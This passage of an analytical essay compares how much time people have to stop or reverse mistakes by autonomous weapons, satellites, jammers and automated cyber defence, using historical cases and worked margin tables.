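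These counts also leave out most of the dangerous debris, because they cover only trackable pieces, which are larger than about 10 cm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* puts the number of pieces larger than 1 cm, from all causes, at more than 1.2 million. Any of them could wreck a satellite in a collision.

### Viasat and NotPetya

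The prospects for recovering from a cyberattack depend greatly on the type of attack, which a user whose computer has stopped working may not know. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a server with traffic so that real users cannot get through. The data stay intact, and service returns when the flood stops or the victim filters it out, so an attack on the wrong target does little lasting harm. Samson and Brett describe how a pro-Russian group called for such an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish satellite company, but published the address of a European Space Agency website.

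Encryption locks the data, and a working key can unlock them. Wiping destroys the data, so the victim needs a copy from somewhere else.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers wiped tens of thousands of modems used by customers of the satellite company Viasat, overwriting part of their memory. The satellite was unharmed. Five weeks later, Viasat wrote that a factory reset could restore the modems, but that it had already shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online sooner.

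The attack also cut the link to about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines kept running, but technicians could no longer monitor or reset them remotely. The harm in Ukraine is harder to establish. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first called the attack a huge loss for communications, but later said that the military had relied mainly on landlines.

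The NotPetya malware of June 2017 appeared to encrypt data for ransom, but its makers had no way to give victims a key, so it in effect wiped the data. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which its chairman said took ten days. Greenberg reports that some staff kept rebuilding software for close to two months. Recovery also depended on luck, as the malware had destroyed almost every copy of the records that controlled access to Maersk's network, and one copy survived only because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and a White House estimate put the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

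The table also includes Ireland's public health service, which did get a working key. Criminals encrypted its systems in May 2021 and released the key six days later. The recovery times come from Maersk, Enercon and a review of the Irish attack by the consultancy PwC.

| Victim | State of the data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Encrypted with no usable key | Servers and computers reinstalled in 10 days |
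| Enercon, 2022 | Modem memory overwritten | Over 95% of turbines back online in 54 days |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Encrypted, with a key after 6 days | 99% of applications restored in 130 days |

The attack that was easiest to reverse in principle took the longest to recover from. The comparison is rough because the three organisations measured different things, but it suggests that a victim's preparation and resources can affect recovery time more than the type of attack does. Hospitals also had to cancel appointments while they waited, and a decryption key could not undo those delays for patients.

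### Deaths, ships and spares

A death cannot be undone, so the share of harm remaining stays at 100% even if a government compensates the family. In 1996, for example, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when missiles hit Iran Air 655.

Suicide bombers blew a hole in the US destroyer Cole in October 2000 and killed 17 sailors. The ship rejoined the fleet about 18 months later, after repairs that cost roughly $250 million. If it had sunk, the Navy would have needed several years to build another. Either way, a commander in a crisis lasting a few weeks would have had to manage without it.

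How quickly a force recovers from losing equipment depends largely on its spares. A drone crew can replace a small drone in minutes if it has another on hand. A network of thousands of satellites works almost as well after losing one, even though that satellite can't be recovered.

Spare satellites help only if they survive the attack. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes Russian investment in nuclear-armed weapons that could threaten whole satellite networks in low orbit. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes an American assessment that such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites. The radiation would keep damaging satellites in the affected orbits after the explosion and could shorten the lives of replacements.

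### Correcting a mistake after it takes effect

When people can undo an effect, the point of no return moves to a later moment, which depends on how long the victim can cope:

last useful order = moment of effect + tolerable outage − reversal time

Suppose defence software wrongly disconnects a hospital's patient records, and staff can work on paper for four hours before a patient is likely to come to harm. If reconnecting the records takes 30 minutes, someone can order it up to three and a half hours after the mistake. That is far more time than even the safety guidance for plant operators requires.

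If reconnecting takes six hours, the formula puts the last useful order two hours before the disconnection. Nobody can repair a connection that still works, so being able to undo the disconnection gives people no extra time to intervene in this case. They have to stop the software before it acts, as they would a missile.

### Letting machines act alone when people can undo the result

It seems natural to let machines act without approval only where people can undo the result in a tolerable time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for civil software security. An accountable person sets limits in advance. The machine acts at its own speed within those limits, and people check its work afterwards. Any action outside the limits must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

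Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". He also considers how serious a mistake would be, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an enemy could manipulate the machine's inputs. His software could block a suspicious source by itself if the block expired automatically. It could cut off an important computer without a person's approval only if someone had tested automatic restoration.

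Automatic expiry would also suit jammers. A jammer that switches off after five minutes unless a person renews the order limits the damage even if its owners lose contact with it or don't notice the harm.

The table applies the reversibility rule to military acts, on the assumption that people have set sensible limits.

| Automated act | Can people undo it in time? | May the machine act alone? |
|---|---|---|
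| Disconnecting a suspicious computer | Usually | Yes |
| Jamming a drone | The jamming, but not a crash | Only if the drone is unlikely to hurt anyone when it loses its link |
| Moving a satellite away from another | Yes, apart from the fuel | Yes, within a fuel limit |
| Intercepting a missile | No | No |
| Firing back at the launcher | No | No |

The rule works well for the first three acts and for return fire, but it fails for missile defence. Under it, a crew that would respond nine seconds too late to stop a fast sea-skimming missile would have to let it hit. The rule depends only on whether people can undo the machine's act, but the result of waiting may be just as irreversible. An exception for incoming missiles would solve that problem, but it would probably have covered the Super Hornet, as would the exception in ARI's five-second rule.

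Ghanem's full scheme also sometimes lets a machine take an action that is hard to undo, if an independent check can confirm that the action is right. Such a check is harder to arrange in combat, where it can fail too, as Gettysburg's identification equipment did.

Repairs also take longer when more computers are affected. If five technicians each need 10 minutes to reconnect a computer, they can restore 60 computers in two hours, but 6,000 would take them 200 hours. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand, and it took six days to get 97% of its customers' Windows systems running again. A rule for autonomous action should therefore limit the total number of acts as well as set a standard for each one.

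### When the victim hits back

A fully reversible attack can still lead to irreversible harm if the victim responds with a missile. At first, the victim may be unable to tell whether the damage is permanent. A camera loses its picture while a laser is on it, whether the laser has dazzled it temporarily or blinded it for good. NotPetya's ransom note falsely implied that victims could pay for a key to recover their files.

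Suppose an automated system jams a satellite by mistake. The jammer's owners need 20 minutes to notice and switch it off, and the satellite's users can cope with a two-hour outage, which leaves a margin of 100 minutes. But if the satellite's owners conclude after 15 minutes that the jamming is the start of a larger attack and fire at the jammer, the margin is −5 minutes. The deadline therefore depends on how long the victim waits before responding, which the attacker can only guess.

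Intentions in space are particularly hard to read. In CSIS's discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), the analyst Clayton Swope said there may be no clear answer to why China and Russia carry out many of their manoeuvres in low orbit. An operator who has just lost contact with a satellite will know even less about the cause.

Few public cases show a state answering a digital attack with force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, after stopping what it described as an attempted cyberattack. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so Israel might have bombed the building anyway.

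Most of the evidence suggests that states seem able to tolerate a good deal of reversible interference, at least when they can see that it is limited. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia–Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025, and jamming is routine, yet neither side is known to have destroyed a satellite in response. Western governments responded to the Viasat attack by publicly blaming Russia.

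This record may be a poor guide to attacks on satellites that warn of nuclear missiles. A government that loses its warning satellites might fear that missiles are already on the way, and it could have only minutes to decide what to do. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to attacks on warning and command systems, with no exception for reversible attacks. The Atlantic Council, quoted in ISS Tracker's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns*, finds it "highly plausible" that Russia would consider nuclear or debris-generating attacks in space during a conflict.

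An attacker could try to reassure the victim, for example by switching its jammer off for a few seconds every minute to show that the satellite still works. But this would let some messages through, and a victim who expected a trick might not believe the signal. It would be safer to bar machines from interfering with warning and nuclear command systems, even if the interference is easy to undo.

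## The domains compared

A ship's crew may have 82 seconds to check a target before firing, and the owners of a jammer may have two hours to switch it off. Whether that is enough depends on how long those people need and on the state of their link. The table combines these measures for seven operations. In six of them, a machine has made a mistake, such as following a false track or disconnecting the wrong computers, and its owners try to limit the harm. In the seventh, a missile attack on a satellite, the satellite's owners must act, on the assumption that the attackers cannot recall the missile.

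M marks a measured value or one reconstructed from records, C marks a value computed from physics or geometry, and A marks an assumption. Where a cell holds two values, the verdict is based on the first. "Yes" means only that an order could take effect in time.

| Operation | Time available | Link delay | Human time | Tempo ratio | Recall | Reversibility | Verdict and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
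| Armed undersea vehicle fires a torpedo | 6.5 min (C); 11 min if the target flees (C) | 3 h on average until the vehicle surfaces (A); 7 s each way by sound (C) | 30 s (A) | Under 1 (A) | Only with a link | None | No, −2.9 h |
| Ship missile defence | 82 s (C); 21 s against a fast missile (C) | Almost none, with the crew on board (A) | 30 s (A); 5 min without an order on the Truman (M) | 6 (A) | For up to 25 s after firing (C) | None | Yes, +52 s |
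| Remotely piloted aircraft | 10 min before release (A); 3.5 h in one case (M) | Up to 1 s each way (M) | 30 s (A) | Under 1, since it waits for approval (A) | Mainly before release | None | Yes, +9 min |
| Autonomous land-attack drone | 57 s for the last mile (C) | No link in the last mile (A) | 30 s (A) | 1 at most (A) | None without a link | None | No, as no order can arrive |
| Missile attack on a satellite | 10 min (C) | 36 min on average (C) | 3 min (A) | 1 at most (A) | None (A) | None, and debris may last for decades | No, −31 min |
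| Satellite jamming | 2 h of tolerable outage (A) | Almost none (A) | 20 min (A) | 1 (A) | At any time | Full, apart from harm during the outage | Yes, +100 min |
| Automated cyber response | 4 h of tolerable outage (A) | Almost none (A) | 30 min (A) | 60 (A) | At any time | 2 h to reconnect 60 computers (C) | Yes, +90 min |

Every margin depends on at least one assumption, so the difference between seconds and hours matters here, and the exact number does not.

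### Why the margins differ so much

The torpedo takes six and a half minutes to cover 10 km. A crew that saw the mistake at launch would need only 35 seconds to stop it, including five for the torpedo to turn away or shut down. But the vehicle is out of acoustic range and surfaces every six hours, so its owners learn about the attack three hours later on average.

If a supervising ship came within 10 km, sound could carry the messages, provided the torpedo could receive them. Whether the order arrived in time would then depend on how much data the vehicle sent first. After a 200-character notice, the order would arrive with more than five minutes to spare, but if the supervisor insisted on seeing a one-megabyte image, it would come almost eight minutes too late. In practice, the supervisor would have to trust the vehicle's own description of its target or let the torpedo run.

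The most extreme undersea case is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicle that Vladimir Putin described in 2018. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it could in theory wait off an enemy coast for years, though its existence is disputed. Its operators would have those years to call off an attack, but only if the vehicle could still receive their orders.

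On a ship, the link is not a problem because the crew sit close to the controls. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second, they have 82 seconds and can spend 30 of them checking it. At 900 metres a second, they have only 21 seconds. The last layer of defence leaves even less time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses the Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships carry for last-ditch defence, alongside the argument that required reaction times will shrink below what people can manage. If such a gun opens fire at 2 km (an assumed range), the slower missile is under seven seconds away and the faster one just over two, which is too little time for anyone to check a target.

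A one-second delay hardly affects the remotely piloted aircraft's nine-minute margin, but even a large margin guarantees little. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for about three and a half hours. According to CNA (2018), a US research organisation that works for the Navy, analysts studying the drone's video at another site reported that children were present. They had no direct line to the troops on the ground, who heard only the Predator crew's more threatening version. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

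Those three and a half hours were 420 times the 30 seconds in the table. The link also carried messages, but the people who received the most important one did not pass it on.

Speeds vary widely on land. An armed ground robot moving at 10 km an hour takes six minutes to cover a kilometre, and an operator within radio range could easily stop it. A small attack drone covers the same distance in 36 seconds. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes two limited uses of autonomy in such weapons: "last mile" systems, which finish an attack within narrow bounds, and systems that act on their own only if they lose contact. At the drone's speed of about 28 metres a second, a literal last mile takes 57 seconds.

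The operator can still correct a mistake that shows up earlier. If the drone is 3 km from the target when the operator sees that it has picked the wrong building, about 50 seconds remain before the link drops, and the operator needs 30. The "no" in the table applies to mistakes that become visible in the last mile, where the camera shows the most detail. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no link at any distance.

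In space, the missile takes 10 minutes to reach the satellite. In the table, the satellite's owners need three minutes to learn of the launch and decide, and the satellite needs two more to move clear. That would leave five minutes to spare, but the owners must wait an average of 36 minutes for contact. With one 10-minute pass every 90 minutes, the satellite would be in contact, or about to be, in roughly one launch out of six, though an attacker who knew the schedule would avoid those times.

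An attacking satellite that needs four hours to arrive would leave the same owners more than three hours to spare, even with the average wait. Both attacks target a satellite in low orbit.

The jammer has the largest margin because an order to stop is still useful after the attack takes effect. This is also true of the cyber response, but the systems it has already affected must then be restored. Suppose a hospital's defence software wrongly disconnects two computers a minute, and staff need half an hour to notice and stop it. By then 60 computers are offline. Five technicians who each need 10 minutes per computer can reconnect them in two hours, which is 90 minutes before staff can no longer cope on paper. Software that wiped the computers by mistake would leave a much smaller margin, because recovering from lost data can take weeks or months.

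### Changing one assumption at a time

These verdicts could depend on the figures chosen, so the next table changes one assumption at a time: jamming cuts the link, a wire or relay keeps it unbroken, an alert crew responds in half the time, or the weapon or software works three times as fast.

| Operation | Original verdict | Link cut | Unbroken link | Crew twice as fast | Machine three times as fast |
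|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed undersea vehicle | No | No | Yes, +5.9 min | No | No |
| Ship missile defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, −9 s |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | Yes | No, if its software then attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous land-attack drone | No | No | Yes, +22 s | No | No |
| Missile attack on a satellite | No | No | Yes, +5 min | No | No |
| Satellite jamming | Yes | No, unless it switches itself off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
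| Automated cyber response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, −2.5 h |

Each of the seven verdicts on whether people have time to intervene changes once. Five change because of the communications link and two because of the machine's speed. A faster crew doesn't change any of them.

The torpedo's unbroken link would be a wire back to a crew, the attack drone's would be an optical fibre, and the target satellite's would be relays through other satellites.

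Jamming a remotely piloted aircraft is harmless if the aircraft is designed to hold its fire when it loses its link, but dangerous if it is designed to let software take over. The danger from a jammer that loses contact with its owners also depends on what it is designed to do by default.

A faster missile leaves the ship's crew less time to act, whereas faster defence software leaves the hospital with more computers to reconnect. At three times the speed, the software disconnects 180 computers instead of 60 before anyone stops it, and reconnecting them takes six hours. The factor of three is arbitrary, and the results differ slightly with a factor of two. The ship's crew would still have six seconds to spare, but the hospital would be half an hour late.

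Training crews to react faster helps only where the margin is close to zero. Against the fast missile, a crew that needed 15 seconds instead of 30 would act six seconds early instead of nine seconds late. Where the margin is −31 minutes or −2.9 hours, training cannot close the gap, and the money would be better spent on communication links.

If the ship's crew took five minutes to react, as long as the Truman's staff went without giving an order, they would be more than three and a half minutes too late even against the slow missile. The fibre-guided drone would also hit before its operator reacted.

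### Are domains the right unit?

One objection to comparing domains is that systems within a domain differ more than the domains do. The space rows support this objection, since the owners of a missile's target are half an hour too late to intervene, while a jammer's owners have 100 minutes to spare. The two anti-radar weapons that Scharre compared also support it, since HARM flies for minutes and Harpy for hours.

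As a rough test, the verdicts in the sensitivity table can be predicted better from whether a person could reach the machine before the point of no return than from the domain. The table contains 35 verdicts, including the original ones. Always guessing the more common verdict for each domain would get 25 right. Guessing only from whether a person could reach the machine in time would get 33 right, missing the fast missile and the fast defence software.

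The cases are invented, so the count does not show how often each situation arises in real forces. If anything, it overstates how well domain predicts the result, because five of the six domains have only one operation in the table. For space, the only domain with two, the prediction is no better than chance.

The domain is a poor guide to whether people can intervene, but a commander can tell from it why a link might fail. Under water the cause is the sea itself, on land and in the air it is usually jamming or a building in the way, and in orbit it is a lack of ground stations and relays.

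Technologies can also be grouped by effect. For *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, a study of nuclear crises, Favaro (2021) asked experts to score 10 technologies and used machine learning to sort them into clusters. One cluster could "compress" the time for decisions. Another could "distort" the information that leaders receive, for example through deepfakes or false satellite signals. The experts worried most about this cluster.

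Her study examined escalation to nuclear war, using the United Kingdom as its example, so its findings don't apply directly to a ship or a hospital network. But they fit the shootdowns by the Gettysburg and the Vincennes, whose crews acted on a mistaken understanding of the situation.

### What earlier comparisons found

Earlier writers mostly compared domains in passing, and speed was usually their main concern. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer observe that autonomy was most advanced in the air and under water, where there is less clutter to confuse a machine. They expect speed to "reign supreme, regardless of the domain", with humans staying involved only where a force could accept communication delays of a few seconds and a few minutes of thought without losing the fight.

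The table supports this for ship defence and fast software, but not for weapons under water. A torpedo travels at only about 26 metres a second, and better software will not make it faster. People lose control of it because they cannot communicate with it. Altmann and Sauer mention that autonomous weapons can operate without a communications link, but they give more weight to the split second saved by not waiting for an operator.

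The table leaves out their main worry, which is that two swarms of drones could be close together during a crisis, each ready to react to the first sign of attack, when one mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. If the swarms are 500 metres apart and each flies at the other at 28 metres a second, they meet in nine seconds. A person who needs 30 seconds to intervene would be 21 seconds late, even with a perfect link. Speed would decide whether a person could intervene in that situation, which could arise over land or sea.

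Scharre also attributes the loss of human control to speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes air and missile defence as a "very narrow domain today of machine control", and expects that domain to grow over several decades until swarms fight along an entire front. The table suggests that the area already beyond human control is wider than he describes. Operators cannot intervene once an undersea vehicle has no communications link or a drone is in the last mile of its flight, though neither is especially fast.

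GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of an earlier talk, lists greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices as two features of autonomous weapons. It helps to consider them separately because the undersea vehicle is under less human control but operates no faster.

In his 2026 article, Horowitz asks how AI affects nuclear stability and doesn't rank the domains. He writes that leaders who fear a very fast conventional defeat may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or let subordinates launch them, but that software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time. He concludes that countries confident they could strike back after a nuclear attack are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI.

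Satellites already report a missile launch within about a minute, so faster recognition alone could save at most that minute. Saving more time would require confirming more quickly that the attack was real, which is harder and riskier to automate.

Poor underwater communication complicates any simple ranking of the domains. It stops orders from reaching a torpedo, which makes the weapon's mistakes harder to correct. But it is also part of the reason Horowitz doubts that uncrewed vehicles and sensors will be able to track missile submarines in real time. Submarines that stay hidden can survive an attack, which gives leaders a reason to wait during a nuclear alarm and may lengthen the time they have to decide.

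Recent work on cyberspace roughly agrees with the table. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that states have mostly answered cyberattacks with restraint, and usually within cyberspace. It warns that AI could increase the number of attacks until one crosses a threshold and provokes a response outside cyberspace, and that states may hand decisions to less qualified software because it is faster. Both warnings resemble the hospital case in the sensitivity table, where each disconnection is easy to undo but there are too many for the technicians to handle.

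*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues more generally that military AI raises the risk of accidental escalation when it shortens the time for decisions in a crisis. That seems right for ship defence. It would apply less well to the jammer, whose owners have time to spare but may face a victim who responds quickly.

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, set a different limit on delegation in 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States would delegate lethal authority only in "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". His reason was speed, but speed alone would equally justify delegating return fire at a launcher. A better reason to delegate jamming and cyber defence is that they are the two operations in the table whose direct effects people can most often undo. Work doubted that the restraint would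 last if a rival delegated more.

CNA instead compares settings by the chance of confusing civilians with combatants. It considers underwater operations and air defence among the easiest settings for telling the two apart, because civilians there are rare or simple to identify, and suggests that militaries introduce lethal autonomy in such places first. By the measures used here, however, those are two of the hardest settings in which to stop a mistake, so a military that followed this advice would start where people could do little about the errors that occurred.

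That may still be a sensible trade-off under water, where a vehicle might meet only enemy submarines for days. It looks worse in air defence, where CNA acknowledges that friendly fire remains a risk. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns were all friendly fire.

### Control before launch

All these margins concern the last minutes or hours, but people make most of their choices earlier. Planners decide where a weapon goes, what it may attack, and how large an area it may search and for how long. Some argue that if planners choose well, people can still have control even when the time to intervene at the end is short.

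CNA bases this argument on US operations. About half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, with a person deciding to fire. In one case, soldiers shot at girls cutting grass after mistaking their sickles for weapons. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan moved more of the work to the planning stage. It studied what normal civilian life looked like in an area and placed snipers in advance so troops would rely less on artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions. Training and guidance improved in the same period, so the earlier planning probably wasn't the only cause.

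In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, nobody could have saved the pilot after the order to ready the launchers, but people had much longer than a few seconds to act on each of the earlier chances that CNA lists. Planners had set no safe corridors for returning aircraft. An airborne radar plane was already tracking the two jets as friendly, but the Patriot crew did not match that information with their own unknown track. They also fired without consulting a higher headquarters that might have known more.

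CNA found a similar pattern with drones. In the period it studied, drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at 10 times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames the procedures around the drones, including a complicated chain of command and information that did not reach the people who needed it, both of which were also problems in Uruzgan.

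Some writers would go further and stop supervising each action. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that demanding "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines and leads to micromanagement. They propose commanding an autonomous system more like a trusted subordinate, which is how Western armies already claim to command people. The commander would state the mission's purpose, the acceptable risk and the constraints, then leave the details to the system.

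They concede that several principles of this kind of command apply to machines only in part. Scharre points out that a commander can tell soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, and the soldiers will do their best to work out what that means on the spot. He is unsure whether an AI system would understand the consequences the same way.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more rigid version. They want people to write limits that software can check at the moment of each act, and to be able to revoke a machine's authority. Their design is mainly for commercial AI agents, though one section covers defence. Revoking authority requires a communications link, so only the limits written in advance would apply to an undersea vehicle or a last-mile drone.

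The main objection to this argument is that earlier choices cannot correct an error that nobody foresaw. Scharre writes that controlling a system without real-time supervision requires the ability to predict how it will behave and the ability to correct it when it behaves differently. Planning covers only the first. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all failed when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Anyone could have anticipated the crossing, but no test had covered it. The pilots were on board to deal with the failure.

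Errors of this kind will keep occurring. Scharre cites rigorous testing that reduced software faults to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, which at that rate would contain 2,000 to 10,000 faults. Most would be trivial, but planners cannot write rules for the ones they haven't found.

Enemies make prediction harder still. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that nobody could ever train for, test or foresee a fast exchange between two opposing autonomous systems. Each side would have to test its software against an opponent's secret software. Altmann and Sauer give a harmless civilian example from 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million, which neither seller had planned. But the price took weeks to climb, nobody bought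 the book, and one seller eventually stepped in.

The best-known military example is from September 1983, when a new Soviet warning system reported with certainty that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to respond. According to Scharre in the interview, Petrov knew that new technology often failed, thought it made no sense for the United States to attack with only five missiles, and checked with radar crews, who saw nothing. He put the odds at about even and reported a malfunction, without any prewritten rule for reasoning that way.

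The Uruzgan attack supports both sides. Hours of preparation failed, which shows that planning depends on good information. During the attack, however, the helicopter pilots saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear, stopped firing and radioed that there might be civilians. They were too late to save many of the victims, but an autonomous weapon with no link to a human operator would presumably have kept firing.

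Neither argument is conclusive, partly because the limits planners set work in different ways. A list of permitted targets helps only if the planners anticipated what the machine might confuse with them. A limit on area, flying time or number of shots reduces the harm from any error, including one that nobody imagined. A commander can assume that some fault will occur without knowing which one. Blycha and colleagues describe a similar idea in negligence law, where people must guard against a foreseeable kind of harm even if they could not predict exactly how it would happen.

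Suppose a loitering munition would encounter an average of 0.5 wrong targets in two and a half hours of searching. If it dives on the first one it meets, it has about a 39% chance of making a mistaken attack. Limiting the search to 15 minutes reduces that chance to about 5%, whatever causes the confusion. The munition would also miss most of the real targets, so commanders will accept the limit only when they already know roughly where to look.

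Such limits are the best available safeguard for an undersea vehicle or drone that nobody can reach, and they should be tighter the longer the weapon stays out of contact. They are less useful when even one mistake would be intolerable. A nuclear-armed vehicle limited to one shot could still destroy a city, so planning cannot replace a person who can call it off.
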